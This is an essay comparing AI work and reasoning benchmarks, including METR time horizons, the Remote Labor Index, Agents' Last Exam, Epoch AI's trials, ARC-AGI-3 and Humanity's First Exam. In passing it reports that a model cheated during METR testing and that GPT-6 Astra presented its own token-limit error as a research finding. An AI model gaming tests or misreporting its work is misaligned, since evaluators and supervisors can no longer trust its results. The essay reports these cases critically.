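Each time the task gets four times longer, the model's odds fall to a quarter of what they were. A logistic curve fits this pattern exactly. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

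1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ),

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Here *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, so the curve predicts success on a third of 8-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon for each model. In this example it is one hour, a quarter of the headline figure, and anyone planning to rely on the model would care more about that one.

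A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human four hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work by itself for that long. The model may finish such a task in ten minutes or run all night.

### From two hours to a working week

The first paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recalls a January forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the optimistic end of the range. Within weeks, METR, where Cotra works, estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous best model.

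METR's latest update, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, puts the best models at around a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives that figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two figures are reasonably consistent. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings, and OpenAI released Astra some 17 months after o3, or about four months per doubling. The optimistic end of Cotra's range has turned out to be about right.

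A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but in practice the length of the available tasks limits what it can measure. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them, so the rest relied on estimates (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more in a set of 228, and quotes METR's description of one result as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". These limits make the estimates of time horizons uncertain. Opus 4.6's was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

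METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Faisal, but it cannot keep doing so cheaply. At $100 an hour, a single timed attempt at a task that takes a year, or about 2,000 hours, would cost $200,000. And at one doubling every 3.6 months, the models' time horizon would grow about tenfold before the person finished. Beyond a certain length, testers have to guess how long a task would take a person.

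Cheating is another problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, it caught the model cheating. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaked answers similarly distort scores on written exams, but rarely by a factor of more than 20.

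### How much weight the hours can bear

Even where METR has timed people, the times are rough. People differ in speed, some give up, and a task may have only one or two successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

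The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that stretches every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could make the growth rate wrong.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the standard assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This matters less now for models with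 horizons near a working week, which passed the 30-minute mark long ago. But nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises more steeply, between a week and a year.

Most of these tasks also have a definite way to check success. Many people hire experts for open-ended work that calls for judgement, and Faisal reports that no model in the November update met the bar on such work.

### Work a client would pay for

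Other tests measure whether the finished work is good enough, rather than how long the task takes. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* describes its public part as 220 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, with documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets as the finished work. Experts in each occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

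Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, in which models may browse the web and are compared with each other. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. The ratings have no upper limit, but two models that both do the work badly can also be 400 points apart.

GPT-5.2 had a very different result on the Remote Labor Index, which comes from the same two organisations as HLE. The test has 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with what the paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the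 AI does at least as well as the professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 2.5%.

So the same model did as well as a professional on 71% of one set of paid tasks and 2.5% of another. GDPval's tasks mostly end in an office document, which language models are good at producing. The freelance projects often need specialist software and a trained eye, and the client wants a finished product. Each set is a fair sample of some paid work, but neither comes close to representing all of it, so an announcement that AI can do some percentage of "real work" means little without the name of the test.

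The automation rate has risen quickly since the index came out in late 2025, when the best agent managed 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. The same model answered more than half of HLE's text questions correctly.

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and a set of realistic pictures. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have come from was a misshapen, untextured lump.

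The fake bathroom helps explain why the Center for AI Safety still pays people to do the marking. The Center built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and assesses them as a client would, and adjusted it until it agreed with the human verdicts on four earlier systems. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. To catch the fake, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shape, and AI agents still use that kind of software poorly. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is adequate for comparing models but not for deciding whether one has passed.

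A test can show that AI is able to do a job without showing that anyone would hire it. The projects cost clients $600 on average, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each attempt. If it had used the whole allowance every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, not counting the cost of checking the work. The true figure is lower because many attempts stopped short of the limit, and it will fall as computing gets cheaper.

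These projects also undermine the time horizon as a general measure. The professionals recorded how long each project took them, and the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. "A week of human work" is therefore a reasonable description of what AI can do in software, but it is misleading for work in general.

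### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, the newest of the large work tests, borrows its name from HLE. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley, launched it in June 2026. They call it "last" partly because passing it should show that an agent is ready to do sustained, valuable work in a profession, and partly because the tasks are at the edge of what current systems can do. The second reason was bound to go out of date, and the team expects to keep adding tasks.

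It has about 1,500 tasks in 55 fields. The team derived the fields from the American government's list of occupations, leaving out work that is mainly physical. Experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent gets a computer with the right software installed, a description of the job and the input files. It has up to five hours and may use the mouse, write code or both.

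Code does nearly all the marking. For a job in a machine shop, the program might first check whether the cutting tool collides with anything, and give zero if it does. If it doesn't, the program measures how closely the finished surface matches the design. If a picture or video needs judging, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about it, and code adds up the answers. This is quicker and more consistent than asking experts, and it avoids the problem of AI judges marking too generously.

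The drawback is that the experts could contribute only work that a program can check. Sun and colleagues give the example that "Design an RPG game with monsters" is not an acceptable task, but reproducing an existing game is, because a program can compare the copy with the original. A game designer's job is mostly the first kind of task. HLE had to leave out proofs and essays for the same reason, and moving from questions to projects has not removed this restriction.

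The team sorted the public tasks into three tiers. The table gives the share of tasks on which several systems earned full marks, as of the paper's October version.

| Agent software and model | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
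| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Grok CLI with Grok 4.3 | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 6.6% |

In the hardest tier, a score of 2.6% means solving one task out of 38, and most systems solved none. Spending more did not reliably improve results. Fable 5's runs cost about $2,400 in total, while the runs of Codex with GPT-5.5 cost about $570 and did about as well.

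Sun and colleagues also examined the failures of one system, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the job or choosing a bad approach, which they attributed mainly to missing professional knowledge. When the agent did not know how a specialist would use the proper software, it tended to write a makeshift script instead. This finding gives some support to HLE's defenders, since knowing a subject evidently matters for working in it.

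Newer models have done better. Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, published a later leaderboard on its *Agents' Last Exam* page. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 38.2% of the 147 public tasks and GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2%. With partial credit, Opus 5.5 scores 63.2%. Only about a quarter of the public tasks are in the hardest tier, so a model could score in the high thirties overall without much progress on that tier.

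Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose a test's fields by their share of the economy or from a government list. They argue that AI will matter far more in some fields than in others, and that much ordinary work will never justify the price of the best models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That choice is sensible for tracking the best models but would be strange for a final test, because a model could pass without being able to do most people's jobs.

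In February 2026, Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* compared how several of these tests get their tasks. It concluded that progress on them will go along with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. Before the test begins, somebody has already gathered the right files, written down what the client wants and decided that the job is worth doing, which is a good part of the work in most offices.

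### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI. It failed every task, though Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the organisation ran a larger test in October, giving six models 11 tasks from its normal work, ranging from designing graphics to writing short research articles.

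Epoch AI marked the results by hand against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely leave the task to the AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Both did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up a style from examples or deciding what was important.

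The mistakes are more informative than the average. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented this as a major finding about what the models could not do. A junior researcher might also set the token limit too low, but most supervisors would expect them to wonder why a fifth of the data was missing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, but it produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while the human designer had made a simple one.

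In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias is a problem in a marker and probably a bigger one in a researcher, who has to notice when a draft isn't good enough.

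Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so a manager at Epoch AI could not have used the index to choose between them.

A model can average 82% without passing a single task, because passing means meeting every requirement. If a report has ten requirements and a model meets each 82% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by Artificial Analysis, gave a similar result in June. In its 91 tasks, a model must sort through thousands of untidy files and balance what different people want. Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

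Work that fails the standard can still be useful. If a researcher needs four hours to write a report, and one hour to check and repair an AI's draft, the draft saves three hours even though Epoch AI would record a failure. The saving disappears when the errors are hard to find, as with Astra's missing data. Hong and colleagues think this is one reason AI's effect on the economy has lagged behind its test scores, and they expect the effect to grow as AI meets the standard on more tasks.

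The study is also small and comes from a single research organisation, whose staff judged work that might one day replace their own. They know best what the work requires, but they may be strict judges of it. The study is still the most convincing of these tests in one respect, because the people marking the work would have had to use it.

Epoch AI had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. The "none of the tasks" result therefore partly reflects which tasks were left in the test. HLE's model filter had the same effect on its first scores.

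Nilsson's fraction is bound to have this problem, because once a machine does part of a job well and cheaply, employers stop paying people for that part, and the job becomes whatever remains. A bookkeeper in 1950 spent much of the day adding columns of figures. Nobody would now put that in a test of bookkeeping, and a machine that could do everything a bookkeeper did in 1950 would not qualify for the job today. To keep the employment test from changing, its organisers would have to fix a list of jobs as they stood in a particular year. A machine could then pass by doing all the work of 2026, even if people by then earned their living from other work.

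## Should the final test be made of easy questions?

Most of the candidates so far test AI on tasks that people find difficult or get paid for. But François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

Chollet's criterion describes a search more than an exam. Somebody thinks of a task, confirms that most people can do it, and tries it on the best AI available. The AI lacks something people have as long as they keep finding tasks it fails, and it has caught up once they can't find any despite serious effort. The searchers need no expertise. Training a model on all the old tasks doesn't satisfy the criterion if people can easily think of new ones it fails.

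Chollet was writing about OpenAI's o3, which had just scored 75.7% on the first version of his puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. He expected the next version to be much harder for o3 but still easy for a smart person.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The first version, which Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Solvers need only very basic knowledge, such as how to count and what an object is, so broad factual knowledge helps a model little.

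ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but made the rules harder to guess, for example by combining several in one puzzle. The organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", meaning reasoning about a new problem that someone has already laid out. The new version's 135 games come without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI receives a 64-by-64 grid of numbers standing for colours and a list of allowed actions. The AI has to experiment to find out which parts of the grid are objects, what the actions do and how to win.

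The score depends on how many actions the AI needs on each level, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means the AI finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. People have solved all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, though this doesn't mean any one person could solve them all.

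The best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives newer results, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score given |
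| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. This setup is better for comparing companies' models, because they all work under the same conditions. The other setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

The software around a model had made an even larger difference in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema. Schema has the model write a game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The low scores that summer were therefore weak evidence that the models could not work out an unfamiliar game. By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar with the organisers' own software,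 turning games into logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them.

On 96% of the levels in its 99.9% run, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. The run was expensive, at $18,817, but models can now learn this kind of game about as well as people.

### What a high ARC score leaves open

AI systems can now also solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A yearly competition offers prizes for systems that run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the largest commercial models. Faisal reports that the best entry scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model. Its agents write programs to transform the grids, test those programs on the examples and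 revise the answers.

Some much narrower systems did surprisingly well. A neural network trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report 13.33% on a public set of the puzzles for a program that is clearly not a general intelligence. It has no neural network and took 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

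So a good score is poor evidence of generality, but failure on puzzles that people find easy was informative when AI systems still failed them. This fits the series' stated aim of measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and learning small games in few moves is only one part of that.

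The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people may not find such tasks easy. If the organisers have to give up puzzles that almost anyone can solve, that would suggest they are running out of easy puzzles that AI can't solve, at least on coloured grids. But AI still failed plenty of easy questions about photographs.

### Mugs and neon signs

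On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, whose name is an obvious response to Humanity's Last Exam. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising. The answer is 4. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) first collected popular social media posts that showed new models making silly mistakes. They assembled 500 trial questions from these posts, other lists of failures and some elementary exams. They then used the trial to draw up a list of 23 simple abilities, such as adding whole numbers, understanding cause and effect, and following an instruction to avoid something.

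They then wrote new questions, each meant to test only one of the abilities. Reviewers checked that each question was easy to explain, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that it had what the researchers call "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd. They also tried each question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong.

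This produced 321 questions, of which 136 became the starting points for the exam. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each has three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but not the underlying logic. The exam therefore has 544 questions, in 136 families of four. Three of the 23 abilities, including reasoning by analogy, ended up with no questions.

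The researchers tested 18 models, without search or code. They report several measures, three of which matter most here.

| Measure | What it asks | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Is the answer right on a single try? | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | Can the model succeed at least once in four tries? | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | Is every answer right, on all four tries at all four questions? | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

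The strictest measure requires 16 correct answers for each family. The researchers sampled six answers to every question. In the usual method for such measures, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, one wrong answer out of six lowers a question's score on a four-try test from 1 to one-third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers leave out the wrong one.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strictest measure. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, scored 80.5% on the strictest measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it succeeded at least once on nearly every family. An exam that gave models several chances and kept the best answer would have given all these models almost the same score.

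### Sixteen right answers

If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which is right 97.8% of the time, the chance would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. But it scored 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families.

This clustering could be strong. For example, a model might answer every question in 126 of the families correctly but be right only 70% of the time in the other ten.

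- On single tries, it gets (126 × 4 + 10 × 4 × 0.7) ÷ 544, or 97.8%.
- In one of the ten weak families, its chance of 16 correct answers is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. It therefore passes almost exactly 126 of the 136 families, or about 93%.
- In four tries at one of the weak questions, its chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%.

These figures are very close to Astra's. Other patterns could produce the same totals, but the model's mistakes can't be spread evenly over the exam.

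The best model fails one in thirteen families of easy questions, but only about one in 45 of its individual answers is wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, mistakenly concludes that it fails about one in thirteen questions. The model will usually answer a single question from this exam correctly, but someone who keeps asking about one of its weak spots will soon get a wrong answer.

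The clustering matters for AI agents that work without supervision. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates compound when a task has many steps, as they would for a robot making coffee. That assumes errors are independent. If they cluster, an agent might complete hundreds of steps and then fail repeatedly at one. This is easier to manage because a few trial runs will often expose the weak step.

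Asking a model the same question several times only partly makes up for its unreliability. If a model is right 70% of the time and a user takes the majority answer from five independent tries, the chance of a correct result rises to about 84%, which is still low for a task as easy as counting mugs.

### Most of the mistakes are about pictures

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. In 31% of the wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in 23% it miscounted objects.

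This is partly because 58% of the exam's questions include an image. But even if all the other mistakes were on text questions, models would still have got questions with images wrong about twice as often as text questions. If some of the other mistakes were on questions with images, the difference is larger.

Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning time helped much less with vision than with text and symbols. This is probably because reasoning can correct a bad deduction but doesn't help when the model keeps reasoning from a misreading of the picture. People look again when they are unsure. A model might do better if it could examine parts of an image more closely, or use software to do so, but the exam doesn't allow tools.

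This also helps explain how GPT-6.2 Astra can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still make mistakes with neon signs. The ARC games supply the position and colour of every square as numbers, so a model can play them without interpreting a photograph.

### Easy for whom?

The exam is harder for people than its name suggests. At least three of four human raters had to answer each starting question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single try. If that average covers the 136 questions in the exam, more than a third of them got a wrong answer from one of the four raters.

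The top models' single-try scores of 96% to 98% are therefore higher than the human average, though the models also answered the variations. There is no human figure for the strictest measure. If people's mistakes were independent, 90.8% accuracy would give them a 21% chance of getting all 16 answers right, but their mistakes probably cluster too. This would be hard to test, because a person who sees the same question four times will remember the first answer. The exam shows that models are not perfectly reliable, but it has not shown that they are less reliable than people.

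The selection of questions also makes AI look worse at easy questions in general than it is. A question qualified only if at least one model failed it, which is a weaker version of HLE's model filter. Five models answered each question four times, and one mistake in those 20 answers was enough for it to qualify. If every model were 97% accurate on every question, about 46% of the questions would qualify by chance. But questions that all five models could always answer correctly, which may well be most easy questions, were excluded. The effect shows in the mix of subjects, as only three families test general arithmetic and 13 test awkward instructions and restrictions.

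The filter may also have affected the ranking. It used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The exam may therefore contain more questions that Google's and Anthropic's models tend to get wrong, which would favour OpenAI's newer models. Only a strong effect would explain the full 19-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2. Google's best model came third, so Google gains nothing obvious from the result.

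The researchers also chose questions partly for how absurd a failure would look, but a ridiculous mistake isn't necessarily a harmful one. Misreading the date on an invoice could cost more money than miscounting mugs, though it would look less ridiculous. The questions are good illustrations of AI's uneven abilities, but they don't measure how often those abilities fall short at work.

### The case for asking easy questions

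Humanity's First Exam avoids one of HLE's worst problems, which is disputed answers. Experts have argued over HLE's answer key for more than a year, but almost anyone can look at a picture and count the steaming mugs. The test should also be cheap to extend, since question writers need imagination but not a doctorate.

A test of easy questions also shows differences that broader scores obscure. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, but Astra is far more consistent on these easy questions. That consistency would matter to a company that wants software to read thousands of gauges or labels.

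But developers can train models for it, as with any fixed exam, even though DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private. A model trained on a million pictures of mugs and signs might get full marks and still get questions about socks on a washing line wrong.

Chollet's criterion deals with this better, because the searchers can move on to the question about socks. DeepMind is now running a similar search, a public competition that offers $50,000 in prizes until 15 December for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong. If thousands of people one day tried for three weeks and found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence than a perfect score on the existing exam. It still would not prove that no such question existed, because people might have run out of ideas or patience.

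The criterion also needs a rule about which tasks count. Loading a dishwasher is easy for most people, so if physical chores count, AI has to pass a version of the coffee test. Saying whether soup needs salt is also easy for people, but an AI that can't taste would fail however intelligent it was. Chollet's wording is most useful for tasks where the person and the machine get the same information.

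A more serious objection is that easy tasks may be the wrong place to look for the effects of AI. Rojas argues that people are unlikely to trust a model with complicated problems if it cannot reliably solve simple ones. But they do when they can check its work or when its weak spots lie elsewhere. Fable 5.2 fails about a quarter of the families in this exam, yet it beat Astra by 17 points on Epoch AI's own research and office tasks. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that DeepMind published these results.

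An AI can also do harm while it still fails easy questions. It doesn't need to be able to read a neon sign to break into a bank's computers, so anyone who waits until it stops making silly mistakes before taking it seriously could wait far too long.

A silly mistake also doesn't always reveal a lack of general intelligence. If AI systems set the exam, they could easily find questions that they answer instantly and people get wrong, such as how many times the letter "e" appears on this page. In a well-known optical illusion, people see two equal lines as different lengths even after measuring them.
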